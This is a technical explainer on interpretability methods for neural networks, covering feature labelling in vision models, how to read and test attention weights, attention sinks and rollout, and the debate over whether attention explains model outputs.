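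Vision researchers in 2025 and 2026 usually label features by looking at dataset examples. *From Activation to Intervention* (Gu, Beattie and colleagues, 2026) describes retrieving the images or regions that most activate a feature as common practice. *Beyond Interpretability* (2025) uses this method and found that the top photographs for one feature shared a white throat and black eyes. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) also calls the method common, but found top images uninformative for early layers, where a feature may be active in only one small patch. It shows the top patches instead, following the common practice of looking at top tokens in language models. Some researchers still generate images for features, as in *SALVE*.

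Dataset examples have their own weakness, since a feature for the colour of a bird's tail and one for its shape can have nearly the same top photographs. Gu and colleagues therefore change a feature's activation inside the network and turn the result back into an image. For each small patch of the photograph, they compute

new activations = old activations + (γ − 1) × z × w

where z is the feature's activation, w is its direction and γ is the chosen multiplier. Setting γ to 1 changes nothing, 0 removes the feature and 2 doubles it. A separately trained decoder then draws the picture that corresponds to the new activations. In one example, the top photographs left it open whether a feature responded to pale tail feathers, the position of the tail or a bird in flight. Increasing the feature turned the tail white and so pointed to the colour.

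They tested each kind of evidence on 1,000 features per setting. For every feature they used five pairs of new photographs that were similar overall but activated the feature very differently. A language model, not a person, had to predict which photograph of each pair had the higher activation. For photographs of birds and the vision model DINOv3, the results were:

| Evidence given to the language model | Accuracy |
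|---|---|
| Written description | 62.8% |
| Top photographs | 66.3% |
| Top photographs and altered images | 68.2% |
| Top and bottom photographs | 73.0% |
| Top and bottom photographs and altered images | 74.8% |

Adding altered images to the photographs with the highest and lowest activations improved accuracy in seven of eight combinations of data set and model. Photographs with low activations helped more here and need no extra software, so they should come first. The altered images are also imperfect evidence, because the target feature changed in the intended direction only 64.4 per cent of the time when Gu and colleagues monitored it.

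The written description was the least helpful evidence, although the same language model had written it from the top photographs. Most users of these features see short labels, so it makes sense to test the label as well as the pictures it is based on. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) likewise treats explanations from sparse autoencoders as hypotheses to test.

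Testing every unit with people is expensive. In 2023, Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that their procedure would cost about 25,000 dollars for the roughly 7,000 units of GoogLeNet. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) proposes automatic scores for how clearly a unit's examples share a theme and whether they show several unrelated things. It also includes user studies that compare such scores with human judgement. These scores can help researchers decide which units to examine more closely.

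### A checking procedure

For a small number of important units, a researcher can check a generated image in four steps:

1. Generate images from several random starts, with and without a diversity term, and write down the activation of each. If the images show different subjects, treat the unit as polysemantic until there is evidence against it. If their activations are far above those of any photograph, compare how the network processes the two kinds of image layer by layer, as Geirhos and colleagues did.
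2. Collect natural examples from the whole activation range, including middling, near-zero and very low values. Mix them up, hide the activations and sort the examples by whether they fit the proposed label. An example that fits but has a low activation is as informative as one that doesn't fit but has a high activation.
3. Ask people who did not write the label to predict which of two new inputs activates the unit more. Guessing on 100 pairs gives 50 correct answers on average, with a standard deviation of 5, so 60 correct answers would be reasonable evidence that the label helps. Include pairs from the middle of the range and pairs in which only the proposed cause differs, such as the same sheep with and without grass. A second group that sees only top and bottom photographs will show whether the generated image adds anything.
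4. Ablate the unit by setting it to zero or to its average value, and record which outputs change. For a sparse autoencoder feature, this means subtracting its activation times its direction from the layer. Compare the effect with that of ablating other units that are about equally active. If removing a supposed sheep detector lowers the "sheep" logit no more than removing those units does, the label may still describe what activates the unit, but the network's recognition of sheep doesn't noticeably depend on it.

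## Reading attention weights

A transformer computes its attention weights every time it runs, whereas activation maximization needs thousands of passes through a network. The weights are harder to interpret than to obtain, because a weight is only one of the factors that determine what an attention head adds to the computation.

### Queries, keys and values

Each attention head multiplies a position's list of numbers, or vector, by three learned matrices to get three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. To update a position, the head compares that position's query with the keys of all the positions it can draw on. The closer the match, the larger the weight. The head then adds up the values in proportion to the weights. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, write this as

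Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

The rows of Q, K and V are the queries, keys and values of all positions, and d is the number of entries in a key. The softmax produces one row of weights for each receiving position.

Suppose a text consists of a start marker followed by "cat slept", and a head updates the position of "slept". The query there is (1, 1, 1, 1), and the keys are

- start marker: (1, 1, 1, 1)
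- "cat": (1, 1, 1, −1)
- "slept": (1, 1, −1, −1)

The dot products of the query with each key are 4, 2 and 0. Dividing by √4 gives scores of 2, 1 and 0, and the softmax turns these into weights of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090.

The division keeps the scores from growing with the number of entries in the keys. For random entries with mean 0 and variance 1, the dot product of a query and a key with 64 entries each has a standard deviation of 8. If the scores in the example were eight times as large, the start marker would get 99.97 per cent of the weight. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that such extreme weights make the gradients used in training very small.

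The positions a head can attend to depend on the model. In BERT, a 2018 language model that reads a whole text at once, a head can attend to positions on both sides of the current token. A model that generates one token at a time has a causal mask, which sets the scores of later positions to minus infinity so that their weights are zero. In cross-attention, the queries come from one sequence and the keys and values from another, such as a translation in progress and its source sentence.

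### Weight times length

The start marker has the largest weight in the example, but its contribution also depends on its value vector, since a large share of a very short vector is still very little. Suppose the value vectors have lengths 0.1, 2 and 1:

| Position | Weight | Length of value vector | Weight × length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start marker | 0.665 | 0.1 | 0.067 |
| "cat" | 0.245 | 2 | 0.489 |
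| "slept" | 0.090 | 1 | 0.090 |

"Cat" contributes the most, about seven times as much as the start marker. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, call this norm-based analysis (a vector's norm is its length). They measure the length after multiplying the value by the head's part of the layer's output matrix, because the result is what the head adds.

They tested the approach on BERT with 992 passages from Wikipedia. Many heads give very large weights to the separator tokens that mark where a text ends, but these tokens have short vectors. The rank correlation between weight and length was −0.69 for separators and −0.06 for ordinary words, so a plot of the weights alone greatly overstates how much BERT draws from separators. Rare words tended to have longer vectors than frequent ones (a correlation of 0.75 with frequency rank), while the weights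 were almost unrelated to frequency. In a German-to-English translation model, weight times length matched words with their translations more accurately than the weights alone.

Lengths still leave out direction. If two positions contribute (0.5, 0) and (−0.5, 0), each has a length of 0.5, but they sum to zero. A long contribution may also point in a direction that later layers don't use.

### How to read a head

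1. Choose a layer, a head and a query position. In a classifier, the usual position is the classification token, an extra token from which the network computes its answer. In a language model, it is the last position, which produces the next token.
2. Save the row of weights for that position and check that it adds up to 1. If it doesn't, it may be a column, which shows how much every position draws from a single source.
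3. Combine words that the model splits into several tokens. Add up the weights that go to the pieces of a word, and average the rows that belong to the pieces. Each word's row then still adds up to 1.
4. Plot the row over the text or image, with weight times length beside it.
5. Repeat this for hundreds of inputs and count how often the pattern occurs. Compare the count with a simple rule, such as "always the previous word".

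The last step matters most because a single sentence can support almost any theory. If each of BERT's 144 heads gave its largest weight to a random word in a ten-word sentence, each word would receive the largest weight from about 14 heads.

Plotting all the rows together as a square shows a head's general behaviour. *How Far Does BERT Look At* (2020) describes heads with a diagonal stripe, where each position draws on a neighbour at a fixed distance; heads with a vertical stripe, where many positions draw on the same token; and heads with nearly even weights.

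The right interpretation can also depend on the layer. When the decoder in Kobayashi and colleagues' German-to-English translation model had just received "a" and was about to output "student", earlier layers attended to "ein" ("a"), while later layers attended to "Schüler" ("student").

### Head types in BERT

Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *What Does BERT Look At?*, examined all 144 heads on 1,000 Wikipedia passages of up to 128 tokens. On average, four heads gave more than half of their weight to the previous token, and five gave more than half to the next token. Other heads, mostly in the lower layers, spread their attention so widely that no word got more than about 10 per cent.

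Some heads matched grammatical relations. Clark and colleagues took the word with the largest weight as a head's prediction and compared the best head for each relation with the best fixed distance, such as "two words to the left":

| Relation | Best head | Best fixed distance |
|---|---|---|
| Noun and its determiner ("the cat") | 94.3% | 51.7% |
| Verb and its direct object | 86.8% | 40.0% |
| Verb and its passive auxiliary | 82.5% | 40.5% |
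| Noun and a noun that modifies it ("stock market") | 70.4% | 70.2% |

A rule that always picks the next word matches the high score for noun modifiers. No single head was good at grammar in general. The best one found the right word in 34.5 per cent of cases, against 26.3 per cent for a rule that always picks the word at a fixed distance. Another head linked expressions that refer to the same thing, such as a pronoun and an earlier noun. It was right 65 per cent of the time, compared with 69 per cent for a simple rule-based program.

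In layers 6 to 10, more than half of all attention went to separators. If the weights were even, two separators among 128 tokens would get only 1/64. Clark and colleagues suspected that a head attends to separators when its function doesn't apply. For example, the direct-object head attended mostly to separators at words that were not nouns. Judging by the gradients, small changes to these weights also barely affected BERT's output from layer 5 onwards. The short vectors that Kobayashi and colleagues later measured fit this explanation well.

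### Retrieval heads in later models

BERT is small by current standards and doesn't generate text. In models that generate text, researchers have found heads that copy from earlier text. One kind, the induction head, continues repeated patterns. If "Anna Berg" occurs early in a text and "Anna" occurs again, the head attends to "Berg". Barez and colleagues place the 2022 work on induction heads among the studies that extended mechanistic interpretability from image models to language models.

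In *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked for heads that retrieve a fact from a long document. They inserted a sentence into unrelated text of 1,000 to 50,000 tokens and asked the model a question that only this sentence answered. As the model wrote each token of the answer, they checked whether a head's largest weight fell on that same token in the inserted sentence. The head's score was the fraction of the answer's tokens for which this happened, so nine tokens of a ten-token answer gave 0.9.

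Across about 600 such tests per model, only 3 to 6 per cent of heads had an average score above 0.1, and about half or more scored zero. Switching off the 50 highest-scoring heads, about 5 per cent of the total, brought every model's result on the task below 50 per cent, while switching off random heads lowered it much less. This evidence is stronger than that for most of BERT's head types because it shows that the models needed these heads for the task.

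The tests covered the Llama 2, Mistral, Yi and Qwen1.5 families, all from 2023 and early 2024. The correlation between head scores was above 0.8 for versions of the same base model, but below 0.1 between families. A user therefore has to repeat the search for retrieval heads in each family.

The score also counts only exact copying. *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) points out that the score can miss heads that find a passage by its meaning, for instance when the model paraphrases. The paper instead selects heads by how much attention passes between the question and the relevant text. *DySCO* (2026) uses heads selected this way to improve how models handle long prompts.

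### From hidden positions back to input words

Attention weights refer to individual input words only in the first layer. After that, each position holds a mixture of information from different words. If "it" attends strongly to "cat" in the first layer, a second-layer head that attends to "it" may be picking up information about the cat.

In *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, Abnar and Zuidema (2020) compared attention weights with the influence of each input token in a six-layer transformer that predicts whether the next verb should be singular or plural. They measured a token's influence by replacing it with an "unknown" token and recording the change in the prediction. The rank correlation between attention weight and influence was 0.69 in the first layer, between −0.11 and 0.10 in the next three, and 0.29 in the last.

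Their solution, attention rollout, multiplies the attention of all layers together. Each layer also has a residual connection, which adds a position's old vector to whatever the heads contribute. Rollout accounts for this by averaging the attention matrix W, itself an average over heads, with the identity matrix I, in which every position gives all its weight to itself:

A = 0.5 × W + 0.5 × I

When a model with a causal mask reads two tokens, token 1 can attend only to itself, so its row of attention weights is always (1, 0). In this example, token 2 has the row (0.4, 0.6) in layer 1 and (0.5, 0.5) in layer 2.

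- Averaging with the identity row (0, 1) turns token 2's rows into (0.2, 0.8) in layer 1 and (0.25, 0.75) in layer 2.
- Layer 2 therefore takes 0.25 from position 1, which holds only token 1, and 0.75 from position 2, which holds the mixture (0.2, 0.8).
- The result is 0.25 × (1, 0) + 0.75 × (0.2, 0.8) = (0.4, 0.6).

Without the identity, the result would be (0.7, 0.3), so which token appears more important depends on the treatment of the residual connection. The equal split is an assumption. In a real layer, the old vector may be much longer or shorter than what the heads add.

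On the verb task, rollout raised the last layer's correlation from 0.29 to 0.71. Abnar and Zuidema also tested a small BERT model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative, this time comparing the weights with input gradients. The correlation was only 0.13 with rollout and 0.09 without it. Rollout leaves out value vectors and everything the network computes between attention layers, so *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) treats its results as a description of propagation through attention, not of how the hidden vectors change.

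Causal masks create a further problem because every position can attend to early tokens but few can attend to late ones. Suppose three tokens spread their attention evenly over everything they can see. After two layers, rollout for the third position assigns 0.32 to token 1, 0.24 to token 2 and 0.44 to token 3. Token 1 scores higher than token 2 purely because of the mask. Abnar and Zuidema warned of this bias and recommended correcting for it. *AtMan* (2023) tested rollout on a text-generating model and found that it did poorly. On a question-answering data set, its average precision was 23.1, compared with 73.7 for the paper's own method, which changes attention weights and measures the effect. For images, rollout's maps had large artefacts at the last two patches rather than at early ones.

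### Weighting attention by gradients

Rollout gives the same map whichever class a user asks about, because the weights don't depend on the question. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, solved this by combining attention with gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, replaced the relevance scores with the attention weights themselves, which makes the method easier to implement, and extended it to cross-attention. For a model with ordinary self-attention, the later version works as follows:

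1. Run the model and save the attention weights of every layer.
2. Compute the gradient of the chosen logit with respect to every attention weight.
3. Multiply each weight by its gradient, set negative results to zero, and average over the heads. Call the result Ā.
4. Start with the identity matrix R and update it layer by layer: new R = R + ĀR.
5. Read the row of the classification token.

Suppose a photograph has one patch with a cat and one with a dog, and a layer has two heads. The classification token's weights for the two patches are (0.8, 0.2) in head 1 and (0.1, 0.9) in head 2. Averaging the heads gives (0.45, 0.55), whichever class is being explained. If the gradients of the cat logit with respect to these weights are (0.5, −0.5) and (0, −0.2), multiplying each weight by its gradient gives (0.4, −0.1) and (0, −0.18). Setting the negative values to zero and averaging the heads gives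 (0.2, 0), so only the cat patch remains. If the gradients had the opposite signs, as they might for the dog logit, the result would be (0, 0.14).

Chefer and colleagues tested the 2020 version on a vision transformer. They ran a deletion test based on accuracy (a lower area is better) and compared the maps with outlines of the objects:

| Method | Area under the deletion curve | Pixels that agree with the outline |
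|---|---|---|
| Attention in the last layer | 24.0 | 67.8% |
| Rollout | 20.1 | 73.5% |
| Gradient-weighted relevance | 17.0 | 79.7% |

The deletion result is the better evidence of faithfulness. Applying the method to the last layer alone gave an area of 18.0, so most of the improvement over plain attention came from adding gradients and relevance, not from tracing them through all the layers.

The method discards negative products, so like Grad-CAM it does not show evidence against a class. Its gradients can also vanish under saturation. AttnLRP produces signed scores, so it is a better choice when evidence against an output matters.

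### Attention sinks

In most large language models, an attention plot has a bright vertical stripe at the first token. The stripe marks an attention sink, a position that gets a large share of the weight regardless of its content. *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023) reports that the last token of a 4,096-token text often placed more than half its attention on the first token, in every layer except the bottom two.

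The softmax encourages sinks because a row of weights must add up to 1. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) notes that a head therefore has to assign all its weight even when no position holds anything useful. Giving the weight to a token with a very short value vector adds almost nothing, and *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) found that the first token's value vectors are much shorter than those of other tokens. Its hidden vector, however, is unusually long, so anyone checking for a sink has to measure the value vector instead.

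The causal mask helps explain why the sink is usually the first token. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) notes that every later position can attend to the first token, which can attend only to itself. The first token is therefore always available and unaffected by the rest of the text.

The start marker in the worked example behaves like a sink, with a weight of 0.665 and a contribution of only 0.067. Deleting it would still change the head's output a lot, because the other two weights would then have to add up to 1. They would rise from 0.245 and 0.090 to 0.73 and 0.27, tripling both contributions. A user who hides the sink's column to make a plot easier to read should therefore not rescale the remaining weights, since that would make a head with little effect appear to have a large one.

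Sinks distort rollout even more than they distort individual attention plots. Suppose half of every position's attention goes to the first token in each of 12 layers. Averaging with the identity reduces that to a quarter per layer, so after 12 layers the share left for all other tokens is 0.75¹² ≈ 0.03. Rollout would attribute 97 per cent of the input's influence to the first token, even if its value vectors were close to zero.

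A sink can still be informative. In the models that Wu and colleagues tested, retrieval heads mostly attended to the first token when the model invented an answer instead of finding the inserted sentence. Sinks may also hold information about the whole input and influence the text that a model generates, according to recent work cited in *BOS Summary* (2026). Ablating the sink's value vector while keeping the attention weights fixed would test this for a particular head.

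Vision transformers have similar tokens, often at patches with little content, so a bright patch of empty sky on an attention map may be a sink. Some models therefore add registers, extra tokens that don't correspond to any part of the image. Registers can act as sinks instead, which leaves the map of the patches cleaner. The patches' weights then don't add up to 1, because part of each row's attention goes to the registers.

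Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, added a gate to the attention layer. The gate multiplies each head's output by numbers between 0 and 1, which the model computes from the vector at the query position. A head can then reduce its output directly and no longer needs an attention sink. In a model with 15 billion parameters, the first token's average share of attention fell from 46.7 to 4.8 per cent, and in one layer from 83 to 4 per cent. The model also predicted text slightly better.

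Gating makes attention plots cleaner but adds another factor that the plots don't show. The average gate value in this model was only 0.116. If the gate in the worked example were 0.05 throughout, the contribution from "cat" would shrink from 0.489 to 0.024 without any change in its attention weight. For a gated model, the quantity to plot is the length of the weighted value after the gate and the output matrix have been applied.

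### When there are no weights to read

Some networks, such as convolutional networks and state-space models, have no attention weights. State-space models carry information forward in a running summary of fixed size. Linear attention also uses a running summary and drops the softmax. A user can still calculate a score for each pair of positions, but the scores may be negative and need not add up to 1. Hybrid models combine such layers with ordinary attention, which leaves gaps in any attention rollout.

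Attention weights are difficult to combine across layers in some networks. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* applied rollout to a standard vision transformer but not to Swin-Tiny. Swin models compute attention only within small windows and merge neighbouring patches between some layers, so their attention matrices can't be multiplied across layers as rollout requires.

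Often, the model computes the weights but the software doesn't keep them. FlashAttention, a widely used fast implementation, processes attention in small blocks and discards each block's weights after using them. The output is the same as with the ordinary method, but there are no weights left to plot. Many libraries offer a slower mode that returns the full matrix, which works for short inputs. For a prompt of 100,000 tokens, one head's matrix has 10 billion entries and takes up 20 gigabytes at two bytes each. It is more practical to save the keys and the one query of interest, after the model has added position information to them, and recompute only that query's row, which takes up 200 kilobytes.

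## Checking whether attention weights explain an output

An accurate plot of attention weights does not show whether the output depended on them. Researchers argued over this in 2019, mostly about a design older than the transformer, in which a recurrent network processes a text word by word and updates a running summary called the hidden state. A bidirectional version processes the text in both directions, so the hidden state at each word can hold information about the whole text. An attention layer then gives every hidden state a weight, adds up the weighted states and passes the sum to a classifier. Most of the models had only one such layer, so displaying its weights over the words seemed a natural way to explain the prediction.

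### Do the weights rank words by importance?

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, compared attention weights with two other measures of a word's importance, the gradient and the change in the output after removing the word. Their tasks included classifying film reviews, news and hospital discharge notes, and answering questions about a text. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is the share of word pairs that two measures rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders.

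On IMDB film reviews, τ between attention weights and gradients averaged 0.37, which means the two measures ranked about 68 per cent of word pairs in the same order, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance. For posts about hockey and baseball from the 20 Newsgroups collection, τ was only 0.08 for one class and 0.13 for the other. Removal scores agreed better with gradients than with attention on every data set but one.

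Jain and Wallace also tried a simpler network, in which each word's hidden state depends only on that word. On the film reviews, τ rose to about 0.65. This suggests that much of the mismatch arises because the recurrent network mixes words before the attention layer weights them. Jain and Wallace acknowledge that many unimportant words could lower τ, and that neither gradients nor removal scores are a definitive measure of a word's importance.

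In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) tested a weaker claim, that the weights rank the hidden states correctly, whatever those states contain. They used classifiers with five or ten classes, trained on Yahoo questions and on reviews from IMDB, Amazon and Yelp. Some classifiers had two attention layers, the first over words and the second over sentences, and in these they tested only the second. They set a weight to zero, rescaled the others to add up to 1, and checked whether the predicted class changed.

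In recurrent models that attended to sentences, removing the highest attention weight usually affected the output more than removing a random one. But in 84 to 90 per cent of texts, neither removal changed the predicted class. One likely reason is that several sentences in a text may each be enough to identify the topic, for example in a question about sport.

Serrano and Smith then removed weights one at a time until the class changed, and compared different orders of removal. Suppose three sentences have weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, their evidence for "sport" is 0, 2 and −1, and the classifier answers "sport" if the weighted sum is positive. The sum is 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4. After each removal, the remaining weights are rescaled to sum to 1. Removing the sentence with the highest weight raises the sum to 0.8, so the class changes only after a second removal. The gradient of the sum with respect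 to each weight is that sentence's evidence, so the gradient order starts with the second sentence. Removing that sentence first lowers the sum to −0.29 and changes the class.

The real models behaved similarly. In all 16 models whose hidden states mixed several words or sentences, the gradient order needed fewer removals than the attention order to change the prediction at least 1.6 times as often as it needed more. In ten of these models, the gradient order needed fewer removals in more than half of the texts. Models that attended directly to hundreds of words often kept their prediction until a large share of the words had been removed, so even a correct ranking would have made a long explanation. In models without mixing, attention generally did at least as well as gradients, which fits what Jain and Wallace found with their simpler network.

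### Other weights, same prediction

Jain and Wallace also tested whether different weights could give nearly the same prediction. They shuffled each text's weights 100 times, then searched for weights as far as possible from the originals that changed the output by no more than 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). The model gave one negative film review a score of 0.01, with a large weight on "waste". Shuffling the weights typically changed the score by 0.006, and weights that emphasised "was" instead of "waste" gave the same score. They found very different weights with nearly the same output for many texts in most data sets. The main exception was discharge notes that the model classified as showing diabetes, probably because a few words in those notes are decisive.

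Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, object that this search for alternative attention weights had too few constraints. It chose new weights for each text separately, with no check that a trained attention layer would produce them. An average IMDB review has 179 words and the classifier outputs one number, so it is unsurprising that many sets of weights give the same output. They add that a second explanation does not make the first one false.

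They proposed four tests of their own, on recurrent models with one attention layer:

- Uniform weights. They trained the model with equal weights for all words. If it does as well as before, the task doesn't need attention and is a poor test case.
- Random seeds. They trained eight models from different random starts to see how much the weights vary anyway.
- Frozen weights. They gave the learned weights to a simpler network that sees each word in isolation, and checked whether the weights helped it.
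- A trained adversary. They trained a second model to match the first one's predictions on all texts while making its attention weights as different as possible.

The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of detections that are correct with the share of cases found. A perfect classifier scores 1. SST is a set of sentences from film reviews.

| Data set | Recurrent model, learned weights | Recurrent model, uniform weights | Simple network, uniform weights | Simple network, learned weights | Simple network, adversary's weights |
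|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.404 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Anaemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.873 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| SST | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.812 | 0.824 | 0.592 |
| IMDB | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.863 | 0.905 | 0.700 |

Wiegreffe and Pinter excluded two news data sets because uniform weights lowered the score by less than 0.01. One was 20 Newsgroups, where Jain and Wallace had found their lowest correlations. For notes on patients without diabetes, training runs with different random seeds already produced widely different weights, so finding different ones by search is less remarkable.

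On all four remaining data sets, the trained adversary matched the original F1 scores with substantially different weights. The average distance was 0.41 to 0.51, out of a maximum of 0.69. These differences were smaller than those Jain and Wallace had found by treating each text separately. On three of the four data sets, the simple network also did much worse when guided by an adversary's weights than by the learned weights. The learned weights therefore mark words that are useful for the task, but this test used a different network, so it does not establish that the original model relied on those words.

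The two sides' findings are compatible. Jain and Wallace, together with Serrano and Smith, showed that attention weights in recurrent classifiers are an unreliable ranking of importance, and that different heat maps can be consistent with the same prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter showed that this does not make the learned weights arbitrary, though they also confirmed, using an adversarially trained model, that whole models can predict alike with different weights. Developers can also train models to show misleading attention weights. None of these experiments used a transformer, which has many heads, layers and residual connections, so their numbers do not apply directly to current language models.

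### When an output does not determine the weights

Transformers have a mathematical version of the same problem. Suppose a head draws on three positions with the value vectors (1, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). The weights (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) give

0.6 × (1, 0) + 0.2 × (1, 0) + 0.2 × (0, 1) = (0.8, 0.2)

and the weights (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) also give (0.8, 0.2). A plot would highlight the first position in one case and the second in the other, although everything after this head receives the same numbers.

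This example works because two value vectors are identical, but long texts have the same problem without any duplicates. *On Identifiability in Transformers* (Brunner, Liu and colleagues, 2019) calls attention weights identifiable if the head's output determines them uniquely. Changes to the weights keep their total at one if the changes add up to zero, and they leave the output the same if the value vectors, multiplied by the changes, also add up to zero. With d entries per value vector, these conditions give d + 1 equations, with one unknown per token. If the text has more than d + 1 tokens, there are more unknowns than equations, so a nonzero solution always exists. Every softmax weight is above zero, so a small enough change of this kind keeps all the weights valid.

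When each value vector has one entry, two different sets of attention weights over three positions can give the same output. For example, if the values are 0, 1 and 2, the weights (0.25, 0.5, 0.25) and (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) both give 1. BERT's value vectors have 64 entries, so its weights are not identifiable for texts of more than 65 tokens, meaning that a head's output doesn't determine a unique set of weights. At 1,000 tokens, there are at least 935 independent ways to change a row of weights without changing the head's output.

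Brunner and colleagues propose effective attention, which subtracts the part of the weights that has no influence on the output. In the example with two identical vectors, both sets of weights become (0.4, 0.4, 0.2). With the values 0, 1 and 2, both become (0, 0.2, 0.4), so the weights no longer add up to 1. In BERT, effective attention correlated less with the raw weights as texts grew longer, and it lacked their peak at the separator tokens in the middle layers. This agrees with Kobayashi and colleagues' finding that the value vectors at those tokens are short.

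Later work tried to restore a unique set of weights. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) changes the architecture, for example by using longer value vectors. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) instead replaces effective attention with a version whose weights still form a probability distribution.

Two sets of weights that give the same output still predict different effects when the input changes. In the first example, suppose an edit to the text turns the first value vector into (0, 1). The weights (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) then give (0.2, 0.8), while (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) give (0.6, 0.4). The weights the model computed therefore contain information about its sensitivity to each position, but finding out whether that sensitivity reaches the final output requires an intervention.

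### Attention or saliency?

*The elephant in the interpretability room* traces the dispute over attention as explanation to an unclear goal. Bastings and Filippova find that people who use attention this way often want to know which input tokens were most relevant to a prediction, and that the implied user of the explanation is a developer of the model. They see no compelling reason to use attention for that purpose, even though it conveniently gives one number per token. They ask researchers to state the goal and intended user of an explanation.

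Their advice is sound for that question. A gradient accounts for every route from an input token to the output, including routes that bypass a given head, whereas an attention weight covers one step. But a saliency map does not show how the model moved information from one position to another, so attention is still relevant to studying the mechanism. *Is Attention Explanation?* (Bibal, Cardon and colleagues, 2022) reviews the debate, summarises the main challenges and ends with promising directions for using attention as an explanation.

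### Ablating heads and blocking attention

A researcher can test whether a transformer needs an attention head by ablating the head and comparing the change in the answer's logit with the change from ablating random heads. Replacing the head's output with its average is usually better than replacing it with zeros, because later layers may never have received zeros from that head in training.

Removing a head may have only a small effect even if the head contributed to the output, because another head may take over. Suppose head A adds 2 to the logit. After its removal, a later head B that had contributed nothing adds 1.5, so the logit falls by only 0.5. If the researcher holds B's output at its original value, the logit falls by the full 2. Both numbers are worth reporting, since 0.5 measures the model's loss without A and 2 measures A's contribution in the original run.

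Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic describe what looks like this effect in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (2025). To change the behaviour of the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku, they had to alter the inputs to about 3 to 10 per cent of its attention heads. When they froze the attention weights of all the other heads, they needed to alter fewer than half as many.

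Blocking attention is a more precise intervention. The researcher masks the connection between two positions, as a causal mask does for later tokens, and the head rescales its remaining weights. Information can still travel through other positions. If a prompt mentions "warfarin" and later "this drug", the position of "drug" may already hold the name, so blocking attention from the answer to "warfarin" may change nothing. To remove a source completely, the researcher has to block attention to it from all later positions, in every layer and head.

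### Learning which heads to trust

Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, use such blocking to find out how much each head's weights reveal about the sources of an answer. Their method, AT2, gives every head a coefficient θ and scores a source as

score = θ₁ × (attention from head 1) + θ₂ × (attention from head 2) + …

The attention from a head is the weight it gives to all the source's tokens, averaged over the tokens of the answer.

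Suppose two heads give source A weights of 0.6 and 0.1, and source B weights of 0.1 and 0.7. Averaging gives A a score of 0.35 and B a score of 0.40. If ablations show that only the first head's weights predict the effect of removing a source, the coefficients for the two heads might be 2 and 0. A's score would then be 1.2 and B's 0.2.

To learn the coefficients, Cohen-Wang and colleagues ablated a random half of the sources 32 times in each of 2,000 examples. They adjusted the coefficients until the summed scores of the remaining sources tracked the probability of the original answer as closely as possible. Like the random masks of RISE, this method can also detect the effect of a fact that appears in two places, because some ablations remove both copies.

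AT2 was tested on Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini, with tasks such as summarising news and answering questions from documents. It was also tested on a version of Qwen-7B that writes out its reasoning, where the sources included the model's own earlier sentences. AT2 did consistently better than gradients and averaged attention, and about as well as running many ablations for each new answer. Averaged attention was especially poor for Phi-3.5-mini, so averaging can work for one model and fail for another. Coefficients from a general data set did about as well as those from the task itself.

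Training AT2 takes about 64,000 forward passes. Ablating sources afresh for each answer takes at least 32 passes to reach similar quality, so AT2 saves computation after about 2,000 answers. Once trained, AT2 scores a new answer in less than half the time of one forward pass, even if it has to recompute the attention weights. Cohen-Wang and colleagues also used the scores to discard irrelevant passages from questions in the HotpotQA data set, which improved the model's answers.

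This result answers part of the 2019 dispute by showing that attention weights can predict the effect of removing a source, provided that experiments have first identified which heads to trust. However, the evaluation and the training both measure influence by ablation, so the evaluation favours methods built to predict ablations. A source can also influence an answer without supporting it. If a model misreads a sentence about dosage, that sentence should get a high score even though it contradicts the answer, so people who use the scores as citations still have to read the source.

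### Why a head attends where it does

None of these tests explains why a head chose a position. Kamath and colleagues address this by dividing the attention score, the number that enters the softmax, into contributions from features. They use sparse autoencoders to describe the vectors at both positions as sums of features, plus a constant part and a remainder that the autoencoder fails to capture. Since the score multiplies a query by a key, it becomes a sum over pairs:

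activation of a query-side feature × activation of a key-side feature × strength of their interaction

The strength comes from the head's query and key matrices. In one test, a text mentioned "Aunt Sally", and Claude 3.5 Haiku later predicted "Sally" after the word "Aunt". The relevant heads combined a search for any name with a search for the name of an aunt or uncle.

Suppose a query-side feature has activation 2, a key-side "name of an aunt" feature has activation 3, and their interaction is 0.5. The pair adds 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3 to the attention score for "Sally". If everything else adds 1.5, the total is 4.5. If a competing name scores 2, "Sally" gets 92 per cent of the attention weight split between the two names. Without the aunt feature, its score falls to 1.5 and its share to 38 per cent. When Kamath and colleagues removed the feature from the key side of the relevant heads, the model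 stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead.

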